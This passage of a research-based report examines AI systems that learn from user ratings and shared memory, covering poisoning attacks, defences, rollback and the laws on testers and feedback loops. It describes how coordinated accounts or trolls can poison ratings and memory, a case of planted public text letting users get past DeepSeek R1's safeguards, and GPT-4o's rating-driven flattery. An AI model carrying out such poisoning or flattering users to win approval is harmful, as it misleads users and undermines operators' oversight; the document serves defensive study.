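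They also had a language model remove personal conventions from each record before the agent saved it. This reduced the error rate from 57% to 6% in the messaging system, but only from 71% to 33% in one of the medical databases. The medical agent saves code as well as text, and code can preserve a convention, such as a rounding rule, after the text explaining it is removed.

Another approach is to share experience but not preferences. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested a system that reserved seven of ten places in the prompt for the current user's preferences, but agents still sometimes applied other people's. The paper recommends retrieving preferences only from the current user's store. Doing so would have prevented the mistake about "last year" if the agent had saved the definition as a preference, but it might equally have saved it as a fact about the database.

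### Reach, persistence and undoing

The routes differ in how many people a bad change affects, how long it lasts and what an operator has to do to remove it.

| Route | Who is affected | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time learning, adapter discarded | The user in that session | Until the session ends | End the session |
| Test-time learning, adapter kept and shared | Anyone who uses the adapter | Until the operator resets it or later updates reverse it | Restore an earlier copy |
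| Memory for one user | That user | Until someone deletes the entry or it expires | Delete the entry |
| Shared memory | Anyone whose question retrieves the entry | Until someone deletes the entry or it expires | Find and delete the entry and any records based on it |
| Training on ratings | Everyone who uses the new version | Until a later version corrects it | Restore the previous version or retrain |

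A memory entry is usually the easiest of the lasting changes to undo, because staff can read and delete it without losing anything else. Parameters mix the effects of many messages, and nobody can pick out the part that came from one user. An operator can restore a copy saved before the attack, but this also discards whatever the system has learned from honest users since. Retraining without the bad data would keep the honest contributions but cost much more.

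Deleting the attacker's records may not be enough to end the attack. Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from saving new records while they measured the attack's success, so that only the planted records could affect the results. In normal use, an agent could save its wrong answer to an honest user as a new record. That record would contain a harmless question and the honest user's name, and it could mislead the next user even after staff had removed the planted record.

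Bad content can also survive outside the memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Das and colleagues in which some agents with harmful goals passed those goals on through shared files after the researchers switched off the memory. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared planted content in conversations, memories and skills, which are procedures an agent saves for reuse. Skills were the most vulnerable overall, so an operator cleaning up after an attack should check them as well.

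Some false entries do little lasting harm. In tests on 20 models, *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* found that models corrected planted facts that conflicted with what they had learned in training. But a model won't have learned in training where a hospital keeps a particular patient's data, or that a county changed a rule last week, so it can't correct false entries about them this way.

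Staff also have to find a bad entry before they can delete it. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording which stored items the system retrieves and looking for any that keep appearing in unrelated sessions. This could expose an entry that affects many users, but the system would retrieve an entry about a single patient only when someone asked about that patient.

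## Safeguards for a system that updates from its own traffic

Suppose a town's chatbot retrains every Monday on the previous week's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The town can run checks when it collects the ratings, before it trains on them, and before it releases the new model to residents. Researchers have tested some of these checks against simulated attackers. Support for others, such as releasing a model to a few users first, comes from companies' experience or simple arithmetic.

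### Collecting the ratings

The town first has to decide what belongs in the training data. A resident who gets the wrong fee and a tester annoyed by a refusal may both press thumbs down. A separate "report a problem" button can send the conversation to staff and keep it out of training. Staff can also keep out any conversation they recognise as a test, so that a tester who approves of a funny forbidden answer doesn't teach the model to repeat it. Staff can still use these conversations to correct a page, reword an instruction or add a question to the tests for the next model. This takes staff time, and it works only for tests that somebody recognises. In the small trial described earlier, GPT-5 often failed to recognise them.

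Each rating also needs a record of the account, the time, the question and answer, the model version that wrote the answer, and any training run that used the rating. The record lets staff find everything else a suspicious account sent, though it doesn't block an attack. In the policy report *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend auditable records of what data developers used and where it came from. They point out that spot checks become less useful as datasets grow. If 300 of a million ratings are hostile, someone who reads 1,000 at random has a 26% chance of seeing even one, and that one will probably look like any other thumbs down.

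Banerjee and Aarne also describe a real case of poisoning that involved public text rather than ratings. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1's developers trained the model on that text, and users could then get past its safeguards. A record of sources would have helped the developers find and remove the text afterwards, though it might not have shown that the text was hostile.

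Residents lose some privacy when the town keeps these records, because people ask its chatbot about debts and disabilities. The town can replace names with random identifiers and delete old records. But if it deletes them after three months, it can't trace an attack that began four months ago.

### Six accounts and 40 residents

One week, 40 residents each rate an answer saying that they need a permit to cut down a protected tree. The answer is correct, and 32 of them approve. Six other accounts send 300 thumbs-down ratings on the same topic, and so supply 300 of the 340 ratings, or 88%. A limit on how many ratings each account can contribute reduces their influence:

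| Limit per account | Hostile ratings | Hostile share | Approval of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 88% | 9% |
| Five | 30 | 43% | 46% |
| One | 6 | 13% | 70% |

A limit of five isn't enough here. If a thumbs up counts as +1 and a thumbs down as −1, the attack still lowers the correct answer's average reward from 0.6 to about −0.09, so training would push the model away from it. A limit of one works against six accounts, but 40 accounts could still supply half the ratings. That limit would also discard most of the feedback from a resident who asked several questions about trees. As with the bound on each user's influence, the protection depends on how hard it is to get another account. Many public chatbots don't require an account, so the town might have to limit ratings per browser or network address instead. One person can easily change either, and everyone at the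 public library may share an address.

The town therefore also needs an alarm that compares the number of ratings on each topic with the usual number. It should count ratings before the limit removes any. If the topic normally gets 40 ratings a week, 340 would be hard to miss, but the 70 left after the limit could pass for a busy week. Attackers could also send 30 ratings a week for ten weeks, so the alarm should compare longer periods too.

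The alarm doesn't show why the ratings rose. The council may have just abolished the permit, and tree surgeons may be giving a thumbs down because the chatbot still says a permit is required. Their ratings could look exactly like the attackers' but be correct, so a member of staff has to check the council's current rule. If the permit is still required, staff can leave the topic out of that week's training. If it isn't, they can correct the page that the chatbot reads, which will help residents sooner than retraining.

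*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for checking ratings against an outside source. It studies a learner whose raters may be honest on some subjects and hostile on others. When most raters on a subject are hostile, the learner can't reliably recover the truth by combining their ratings, however it does so, because the ratings alone don't contain enough information. In the experiments, methods based on means and medians failed, while a method that also used outside checks learned whom to trust on each subject. In the tree permit example, the outside check is the council's rule.

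### Screening the content

A model can also read each conversation and reject harmful ones before training. The earlier message-screening results suggest that it catches an answer explaining how to commit fraud more easily than a polite false statement about trees. The town could improve the screening by giving the model the official page to compare with the answer, but the model would then repeat any mistake on the page.

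Screening can also change a fault instead of removing it, as happened with the booking assistant that learned to discourage customers. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) showed that attackers can poison filters that an operator retrains on detected attacks.

### Separating helpers from trolls

A user's pattern of ratings may reveal more about them than a single thumbs down does. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether such patterns help a system learn when its users include both honest people, whom they call helpers, and trolls. Their task was simpler than training a chatbot, since a program only had to learn to classify messages as safe or unsafe from labels supplied by users, some of whom gave wrong ones.

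The messages came from a pool of 30,000 that paid workers had written for earlier research, and 10% of them were unsafe. For half the pool, the workers had tried to write messages that a program would misjudge, such as unsafe text without any rude words. Ju and colleagues assigned about ten messages to each imaginary user, made half the users trolls, and changed the trolls' labels. They used only 200 messages in each training set to keep the task difficult. They then tested the program on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, giving the safe and unsafe groups equal weight, so guessing would give a 50% error rate.

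All the filters in the table below start with the same check. The researchers split the training data into parts, train a program on all but one part, and use it to predict the labels in the part they left out. A label is suspicious if it disagrees with the prediction. They then tried four ways of using this information:

- The example filter removes every suspicious label.
- The user filter removes everything from anyone with too many suspicious labels.
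- The combined filter removes the worst users, then any suspicious labels from the rest.
- The blended filter scores each label partly by the user's other labels.

The blended score is

α*f* + (1 − α)*g*,

where *f* is how plausible the label looks by itself, *g* is the average plausibility of the user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. With α = 0.5, a label with a plausibility of 0.7 scores 0.8 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.45 if they average 0.2. The filter removes labels that score below a chosen threshold.

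The table gives the error rates of the final program. The last column is for a perfect filter, which the researchers could simulate because they knew which labels they had changed.

| Trolls' behaviour | No filter | Example | User | Combined | Blended | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Mislabel 80% of ordinary messages | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
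| Mislabel 80% of difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Often label at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Send only difficult unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The combined filter did best, or tied for best, against five of the six kinds of troll. Removing whole users by itself discarded too many correct examples, because most of these trolls labelled some messages correctly. Two other methods, which changed suspicious labels or gave them less weight, also left substantial errors.

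No method improved on the unfiltered program against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls (last row). They suggest this was partly because nobody else supplied correct labels for the kind of messages these trolls sent, since the helpers sent only ordinary ones. The tree-permit attackers would have the same advantage on a topic that few residents asked about. The user filter removed 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples and no honest ones, yet the final error rate rose from 21% to 38%. An operator therefore has to test the trained model as well as count how many bad examples its filter catches.

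The check behind these filters is also trained on the trolls' labels. In the second row, about 40% of the labels were wrong, so most were still correct. On the tree topic, however, 88% of the ratings are hostile before the per-account limit is applied. A program trained on those ratings would probably classify the residents as suspicious and the attackers as reliable. The town should therefore apply the limit before this kind of filter, and hold back any topic that sets off the alarm.

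Ju and colleagues also tried two of the methods on conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Paid workers rated 31% of users' messages as poor, and 42% of those, or about 13% of the total, as rude or inappropriate. For the test, three workers judged each of 527 messages from 81 conversations. The blended method identified poor messages more accurately than a filter that judged each message separately. This supports using a person's other messages as evidence, but the researchers did not train the chatbot on the messages left after filtering. They also scored messages with an existing safety classifier because users had not supplied labels.

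The simulated trolls in Ju and colleagues' study did not adapt to the filters. A real attacker could send 50 honest ratings and five false ones about trees, so that only about 9% of the account's ratings were false. Ju and colleagues studied a single round of training with two possible labels, and they say it remains unknown whether errors would build up or correct themselves over repeated rounds.

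### Newer tests of defences

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, tried to identify people who choose between answers carelessly. Some chatbots occasionally offer two answers and ask which is better. Cai and Li take the two answers from different models, one usually better than the other. If attentive people prefer the better model's answer with probability μ, a person with attentiveness η, from 0 to 1, prefers it with probability

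1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

With μ = 0.74, an attentive person should choose the better model's answer about 37 times in 50, compared with 25 for someone choosing at random. Three choices are much weaker evidence, because someone choosing at random would pick the better model's answer all three times in one case out of eight. The operator therefore needs users who return often and has to keep showing them answers from a weaker model.

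Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each made 50 choices, then trained a model on the choices of the 80% who seemed most attentive. In the main tests, the model beat its untrained version in 64–73% of comparisons, up from 58–67% without the filter, with gains of one to six percentage points. When both answers came from the same model, the filter made no difference, because careful and careless people would choose each side equally often. The best cut-off also depended on how many users were careless, which a real operator would have to estimate.

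The simulated users were careless, not hostile. A hostile user who always chose the worse answer would probably get a low attentiveness score, but one who lied only about tree permits could score well. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention proposals to pay raters in ways that reward honest answers. That might work for hired raters, but a town that paid for ratings could attract more fake accounts.

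*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* tests a defence against an attacker who reverses existing comparisons, so that the worse answer appears to have won. In the simple models the paper studies, the effect of reversing a comparison on each training step depends only on how much the two answers differ. Suppose *v* is the list of differences between their features, *β* is a fixed training setting and *s* is the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner. The comparison then contributes *β*(*s* − 1)*v* to the slope that training follows, and reversing it changes this to *βsv*. The difference is *βv*, whatever *s* is. A developer can therefore find the comparisons that an attacker would most like to reverse, and remove them or reduce their weight, without identifying the attacker or knowing whether anyone has reversed them.

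In the main experiment, attackers reversed 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons. When they chose those with the largest effect, removing 48,000 high-effect comparisons brought the model closer to one trained on clean data, reducing the distance between them from 0.155 to 0.018. When attackers chose comparisons to push the model towards a particular target, the best version of the removal method reduced the distance by only 9.3% relative to a similar method without removal.

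The developer has to guess the largest number of hostile comparisons. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence discards more honest data. When attackers reversed fewer comparisons, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack. The main results also come from models much simpler than a chatbot, and the 30% test was deliberately severe. *SAFER* (2025) mentions an attack by Wu and colleagues that evaded conventional defences by reversing only 0.3% of comparisons. A defence tested only against heavy attacks may therefore miss smaller ones.

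### Reviewing sensitive topics

The town's staff should approve any change in what the chatbot says about benefits, voting or medicine, without waiting for an alarm, because a wrong answer on these subjects can do harm even if only a few people see it. They don't need to read every rating. In the tree example, one person can decide what to do with all 340 ratings by comparing one answer with one rule.

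Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) cites a review which found that most major papers on training with human feedback did not report how often their raters agreed. The town can check how often its own reviewers agree by giving the same cases to two people who don't see each other's decisions. If they often disagree, the town should clarify the guidance before using their decisions for training.

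Review also delays retraining. A company that retrains its chatbot every five hours may have to leave sensitive topics out of the automatic updates because specialists can't check them in time.

### Testing before release

After the town trains a new model, it needs tests that users' ratings can't change. Staff can write questions with correct answers, as the Government Digital Service does, and never use them for training. The check on GPT-4o that relied on users' ratings would not meet this need, and Cursor's automatic release tests can only catch the faults they cover.

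The town's test also has to include questions about the town's own rules, because in the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, a general-ability score barely moved while the model learned false facts. The town should ask each question many times. If a poisoned model gave the false answer 16% of the time, asking once would usually miss it, but asking 20 times would reveal it with a probability of about 97% (1 − 0.84^20), assuming independent answers.

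The questions should be worded in several ways and ask for full answers, because choosing a statement from a list can give a different result. They should also cover flaws that people have reported, so that every later model is tested on known jailbreaks. Staff have to update the expected answers whenever a rule changes, and check the grading if they use another model to mark thousands of answers.

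### Releasing to a few users first

Next, the town can give the new model to a small share of users while everyone else keeps the old one. This limits how many people an undetected fault can affect, but the staff of a small service may learn little from it. If the service has 200 conversations a week, like Marty's, a 5% release covers ten of them. If 1% of conversations are about trees, staff can expect one tree question in ten weeks. In a service with 400 million requests a day, a 5% release would receive about 200,000 requests a day on a topic with the same 1% share.

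A small operator can instead run last month's questions through both models without showing residents the new answers. Staff can then read the answers whose meaning changed. This would reveal a change in the tree answer even if nobody asked about trees during the trial, but it would miss a fault on any subject that last month's questions didn't cover.

Large trials need measures of correctness and later outcomes as well as user ratings, because the first users may rate a flattering model highly, as they seem to have done with GPT-4o.

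### Monitoring and rollback

After release, staff can look for changes in the answers and in the feedback. Zhang and colleagues warn that riskier answers may start to earn better ratings than safe ones. Ratings may also arrive at fixed intervals, which suggests that a program is submitting them, or praise for one tool may suddenly rise among users in one region. In their example, a travel assistant learns from star ratings, and automated accounts give it five stars whenever it chooses a fraudulent company and one star when it chooses a legitimate one. Staff could expose the change by monitoring which companies the assistant recommends, even if its overall rating improved.

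Zhang and colleagues also suggest recording who submitted each model update, checking that the approved file is the one in use, and looking for unusually large changes in the parameters. They did not test how well these measures work. The check for large changes could flag a legitimate improvement and miss a small change that reverses the answer about trees. The town would still need someone to investigate the warnings, including false ones.

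If staff find a serious fault, they can restore an earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The town should practise doing this and keep enough old versions to restore one from before a slow attack began. With weekly updates, eight saved versions cover about two months.

If the hostile ratings remain in the training data after staff restore the model, the next Monday's training could teach it the same thing. Staff can use the records of where each rating came from to remove the six accounts' contributions, retrain on the rest and repeat the tests. Until they finish, residents lose any improvements from honest ratings made since the restored version.

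### Minority views and valid complaints

Many of these filters treat disagreement as a warning sign, but a person may disagree because the chatbot is wrong. A wheelchair user may be the only one to notice that the chatbot recommends an entrance with steps. Cai and Li's method has a similar weakness, because its simplest form assumes that attentive people prefer the stronger model equally often. Residents who are learning English might consistently prefer shorter answers from the weaker model, and the method would classify them as careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or accounting for their questions, but small groups provide less evidence about each person.

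Ju and colleagues found that a useful filter can also remove a lot of honest data. Against trolls who mislabelled 80% of ordinary messages, the combined filter caught 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were bad. If 80 of the 200 labels were wrong, these rates imply that it removed about 123 examples, including about 57 sound ones. The final program still made far fewer errors than one trained on all the examples. But if those 57 examples all came from one group of residents, the average error rate could hide a serious loss for that group.

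The town can reduce the loss by keeping rejected ratings for staff to read. Staff might review 100 a month, drawn from every topic and language, and count how many were valid. If 20 people had correctly reported a wrong entrance or fee, the town could correct the page and loosen the filter. One well-supported complaint should be enough to correct a fact, however many people approved of the wrong answer. Training on every rating wouldn't protect the wheelchair user either, since hers would count for little among hundreds of others. But this defense of filtering holds only if the town employs someone to read the rejected ratings.

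### Freezing the model

The town could avoid most of this work by freezing the model and letting staff change its instructions, documents and filters. Staff would still need to check what goes into any memory that users share.

The Government Digital Service has shown that a chatbot can become more accurate this way. A correction to a page can also take effect at once, and it leaves a record that residents and auditors can understand. If the correction is wrong, staff can undo it without losing other changes.

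Freezing the model has drawbacks, however. Staff see only some of the faults and can't write a rule for every way that people phrase a question. Training on users' reactions can pick up small preferences that nobody reports, as Cursor's modest gains suggest. Judgments from another model may not replace those reactions. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users notice things that a judge model misses.

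A frozen model can also become outdated, and the supplier may replace it with one trained on other people's feedback. The town should therefore run its fixed tests whenever the supplier changes the model, even if the town never trains a model itself.

A company with millions of users and quick evidence of whether its product worked may gain enough from live training to justify these safeguards. A town usually has too few ratings to learn much from them automatically, and its topics that get little traffic are easy to attack. It can instead use the ratings to decide which answers staff should read first. In the tree example, 300 thumbs-down ratings would move the permit answer to the top of the staff's list, and residents would still get the correct answer while staff checked it.

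## What laws and official guidance say about testers and learning systems

The town in the last example chose its own safeguards. Few laws would have required them, because the strictest rules for learning systems cover only certain uses and, in Europe, won't apply until December 2027. Testers, however, are subject to contracts and computer misuse laws that can deter them from reporting flaws, and most of their protection comes from voluntary promises by companies.

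### Why testers may hesitate

People who use a commercial chatbot accept terms of service that limit what they may ask for. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the terms for popular systems from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic banned jailbreaking and other ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The companies wrote these terms to stop misuse but did not make clear when research was exempt.

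The researchers knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown its plagiarism problem. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. Only three of the seven companies in the study seemed to offer an appeal. Part of this evidence comes from informal discussions among people who did such research, so it can't show how many others decided against it.

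In the United States, a company could also sue testers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. Both laws are decades older than today's chatbots, and it is unclear whether a cleverly worded message breaks either of them. This uncertainty deters testers, because few students could afford to settle the question in court. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

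The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, meaning tests designed to avoid harm and used mainly to improve security or safety. A company can still sue a researcher who isn't charged. The policy also covers only security flaws, so it may not protect a reporter who tests whether a city's chatbot will misstate the law on tips. Longpre and colleagues add that guaranteeing protection from criminal charges may require a statute.

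### Safe harbour and shared reports

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue anyone who tests a system in good faith and follows the company's published rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the testing as authorised access, give up any legal claim over bypassed protections, and waive the terms that forbid the testing. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts, and to offer a transparent appeal to anyone the company suspends.

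In return, testers would report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed time, usually 90 days. They would also respect other people's privacy and avoid disrupting the system or making it worse for its users.

An attacker could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the promise's protection would depend on conduct, and that testers would have to show afterwards that they had kept to the rules, which someone who used a jailbreak to defraud people could not do. They also argue that companies should not be the only judges of good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed them to be in 2024.

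The rule against harming other users is harder to keep when a system learns from its traffic, because testers may not know that the operator trains on their ratings. Under another part of the proposal, universities or non-profits would approve researchers and give them access through keys that identify their organisation. An operator could use the same keys to keep the researchers' conversations out of training. This would help less with a resident who tries out the county's assistant without a key.

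A year later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarised a wider plan from 34 writers. Testers would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, the time, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it breaks. The plan recommends adding how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts, which a screenshot can't show. A new coordination centre would pass the report to everyone the flaw affects, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. The centre would also set how long to wait before telling the public about sensitive flaws.

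No such centre existed, so some of the same researchers built a tool to serve part of its purpose. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, first compared 12 existing ways to report flaws. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little sign that developers shared the reports they received with competitors. The new form has six required fields and produces a report that the tester can download or send to several developers, security bodies and databases at once. The researchers consulted 49 experts about the design, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

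Most of the 12 systems collect the model's name and little else about the version. This is a particular weakness for a model that learns. If an operator releases a new model every five hours, as Cursor has done, staff who test a reported message the next morning will be testing it on a different model. They need the exact time or version number to find the one that failed.

### What companies will pay for

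Many software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, through bug bounty programmes. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. About 40% offered bounties, and 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48 companies mentioned flaws specific to AI. The table shows how often their policies accepted or excluded six kinds of these flaws.

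| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

Some companies explained their exclusions by saying that the behaviour was expected of a language model, had no measurable effect on security, or could not be reproduced reliably. OpenAI noted that some issues "cannot be fixed directly". These are fair reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but weaker reasons to refuse reports. Some companies accept reports of excluded flaws through a separate, unpaid channel.

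Google also explained that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That may not be true if the operator trains on conversations or ratings. The jailbreak might then count as data poisoning, and most of the policies that mention data poisoning accept reports of it. A tester can't tell whether a jailbreak counts as poisoning unless the operator discloses what it trains on. To prove that poisoning works, a tester would also have to change the answers other people get, which the usual rules forbid, so an operator that wants such reports should provide a separate copy of the system for testing.

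Some programmes reward people for finding faults in a model's behaviour. One that Piao and colleagues quote focuses on universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. Of 33 programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws and four paid less. Among policies that mentioned AI, 67% promised legal protection, compared with 18% of the rest.

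These figures cover companies that make AI products. Piao and colleagues left out organisations that only put a chatbot on their websites, so we don't know how many councils, airlines or car dealers invite reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak, that many reporting channels require sweeping confidentiality agreements, and that AI developers grade reports by standards they don't publish.

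Public bodies offer a little more. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, takes reports about any company's systems, but its form is for security incidents and has at least 18 required fields. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University accepts anonymous reports of vulnerabilities. A tenant who finds that a city's chatbot gives wrong advice about rent would struggle to report it on either form. The AI Incident Database, a public register, would accept the complaint but can't make the city correct the advice.

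### Europe's rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act sets a binding rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. High-risk is a legal category that covers uses such as deciding who gets benefits. The fourth paragraph of Article 15, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers of these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loop.

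Feedback loops can arise without an attack, so *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses them under non-adversarial robustness, as one way the data a system receives can come to differ from the data it first learned from. For example, a system might advise a benefits office on who qualifies and learn from the staff's final decisions. If it wrongly rejects many self-employed applicants at first, and busy staff accept most of its advice, the wrong rejections enter the training data as correct decisions. The next version then rejects such applicants with more confidence.

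The fifth paragraph requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they behave. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, among other attacks. The Article lets developers choose the measures, so it doesn't settle whether a cap on ratings per account would be enough. It is also unclear whether a registered user who presses a button the operator provided is an unauthorised third party. The Article specifically mentions attempts to manipulate training data, which suggests that the drafters meant to include such users if they act with that aim.

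The developer of a high-risk system must also consider what the Act calls reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Users made 508 jailbreak attempts in two GOV.UK Chat pilots, so a developer would find it hard to argue that probing was unforeseeable.

### Changes planned in advance

Before release, a high-risk system goes through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the AI Act's requirements. Retraining the system requires a new assessment if it counts as a "substantial modification". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

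Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. An office could therefore retrain its benefits system every week without a new assessment each time.

The exemption's wording includes performance, so on a natural reading, a provider that wants the exemption has to set out how far performance may change, as well as how the system will be updated. "We will retrain on each week's decisions" describes a procedure but doesn't specify how well the result must work. If poisoned data pushed the system outside the planned range, the provider could no longer say that it had planned the change.

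### Which chatbots the duties cover, and when

Most public chatbots aren't subject to these duties because the Act classifies systems mainly by their providers' intended use. High-risk uses include safety parts of certain regulated products and a list of sensitive purposes such as recruitment, marking students' work and judging who qualifies for public benefits. A chatbot that explains the rules on tree permits isn't on the list, and one that explains how to claim a benefit probably isn't either, though it would be if the office used it to decide claims. Wrong explanations from these chatbots can still cost people money, as happened to Air Canada's customer.

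A council can't always leave the duties to its supplier, because the Act counts a public authority as a provider if it has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name. The Act also covers providers outside the EU when people use the system's output inside the EU, but people there would rarely use Van Buren County's property tax advice.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products. The amendment kept the wording on feedback loops, as the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows. Cobalt, a law firm, notes that the Act's transparency duties still took effect on 2 August 2026. These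 require a provider to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, but people can know that without knowing whether it learns from what they type.

### The American model for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to deal with changing software earlier, because makers need its permission to sell many medical devices. If every software improvement needed a new application, makers would either stop improving the software or spend much of their time on paperwork. The FDA therefore lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan with their first application. They can then make the changes that the FDA authorised without applying again, as Ropes & Gray (2024), another law firm, explains.

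The FDA recommends that a maker use its plan to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects, according to Vecchione in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The current version of these recommendations is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Although the guidance on writing a plan is only a recommendation, the law requires permission, so a maker that departs from its authorised plan may need to make a new application.

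The FDA's approach resembles Article 43(4), except that the FDA itself reviews the plan, whereas for many high-risk uses in Europe the provider carries out its own assessment. Both approaches let people review the tests that every release must pass, which is useful because nobody could review each release of a model that changes every five hours, or about 1,750 times a year.

A plan's tests should compare each new version with the one the regulator authorised, as well as with the version before it. If a plan compared each weekly update only with the previous version, and allowed accuracy to fall by up to half a percentage point each time, 52 updates could all pass while accuracy fell by 26 points. An attacker can move a filter in the same way, by staying just inside its limit each time.

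### Voluntary guidance

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks on machine learning and the defences against them. It creates no legal duties, but it gives operators and suppliers a shared vocabulary. A town could use its definition of "poisoning" in a contract, for example, so that both sides mean the same thing by the word. It is less useful for dealing with harm from honest ratings, because it is about attacks.

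The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary. It lists data poisoning among the risks that make AI different from other software. It recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat their security testing.

Advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addresses learning in use more directly. NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* has a part on continual learning that covers secure design and keeping track of assets. Asset tracking would include records of which ratings trained which version. But NCSC's *Machine learning principles* does not specifically cover reinforcement learning, and warns that developers who use it will probably need further precautions. OpenAI and Cursor both used reinforcement learning to train their models on users' reactions, so the advice is least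 detailed for the method they used.

### Would any of this have required a check on GPT-4o?

OpenAI released its April 2025 update without a test for sycophancy. The table shows how each text would have applied at the time.

| Text | Is it binding? | Did it cover the update? | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems | No | Measures against feedback loops and, where appropriate, poisoning |
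| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | Yes, for high-risk systems | No | A new assessment after an unplanned, substantial change |
| FDA change plans | Yes, once authorised | No, ChatGPT was not an authorised medical device | The tests in the plan |
| NIST taxonomy | No | Only as a reference | No particular check |
| UK government code | No | Yes, as advice | New security tests after a major update |

None of these laws or guidance documents required OpenAI to test for flattery. The UK code came closest, but a developer could repeat every security test and still miss the problem, because an over-agreeable model doesn't give intruders access to the system. Companies' bounty policies often exclude false or harmful answers for the same reason.

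The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models such as GPT-4o. They began to apply in August 2025, about three months after OpenAI withdrew the update. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them for risks that could affect society on a large scale. This would include a test for sycophancy only if the developer or the European Commission regards flattery as such a risk.

If the high-risk duties had covered ChatGPT in April 2025, Article 15(4) would have required OpenAI to reduce the risk from the model's outputs influencing its later training, but not to run any particular test. Outputs have this influence if flattering answers win approval and the approval trains the next version, however long that takes. OpenAI could have argued that, because it trained the model between releases, the product did not "continue to learn" once it was on the market. That would be a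 poor reading of the Article, because any company could then avoid the rule by saving up its users' ratings for two months. The poisoning rule would not have applied, as OpenAI reported no attack. If OpenAI had listed a reward from user ratings among its planned changes, along with the expected effect, Article 43(4) might have spared it a new assessment.

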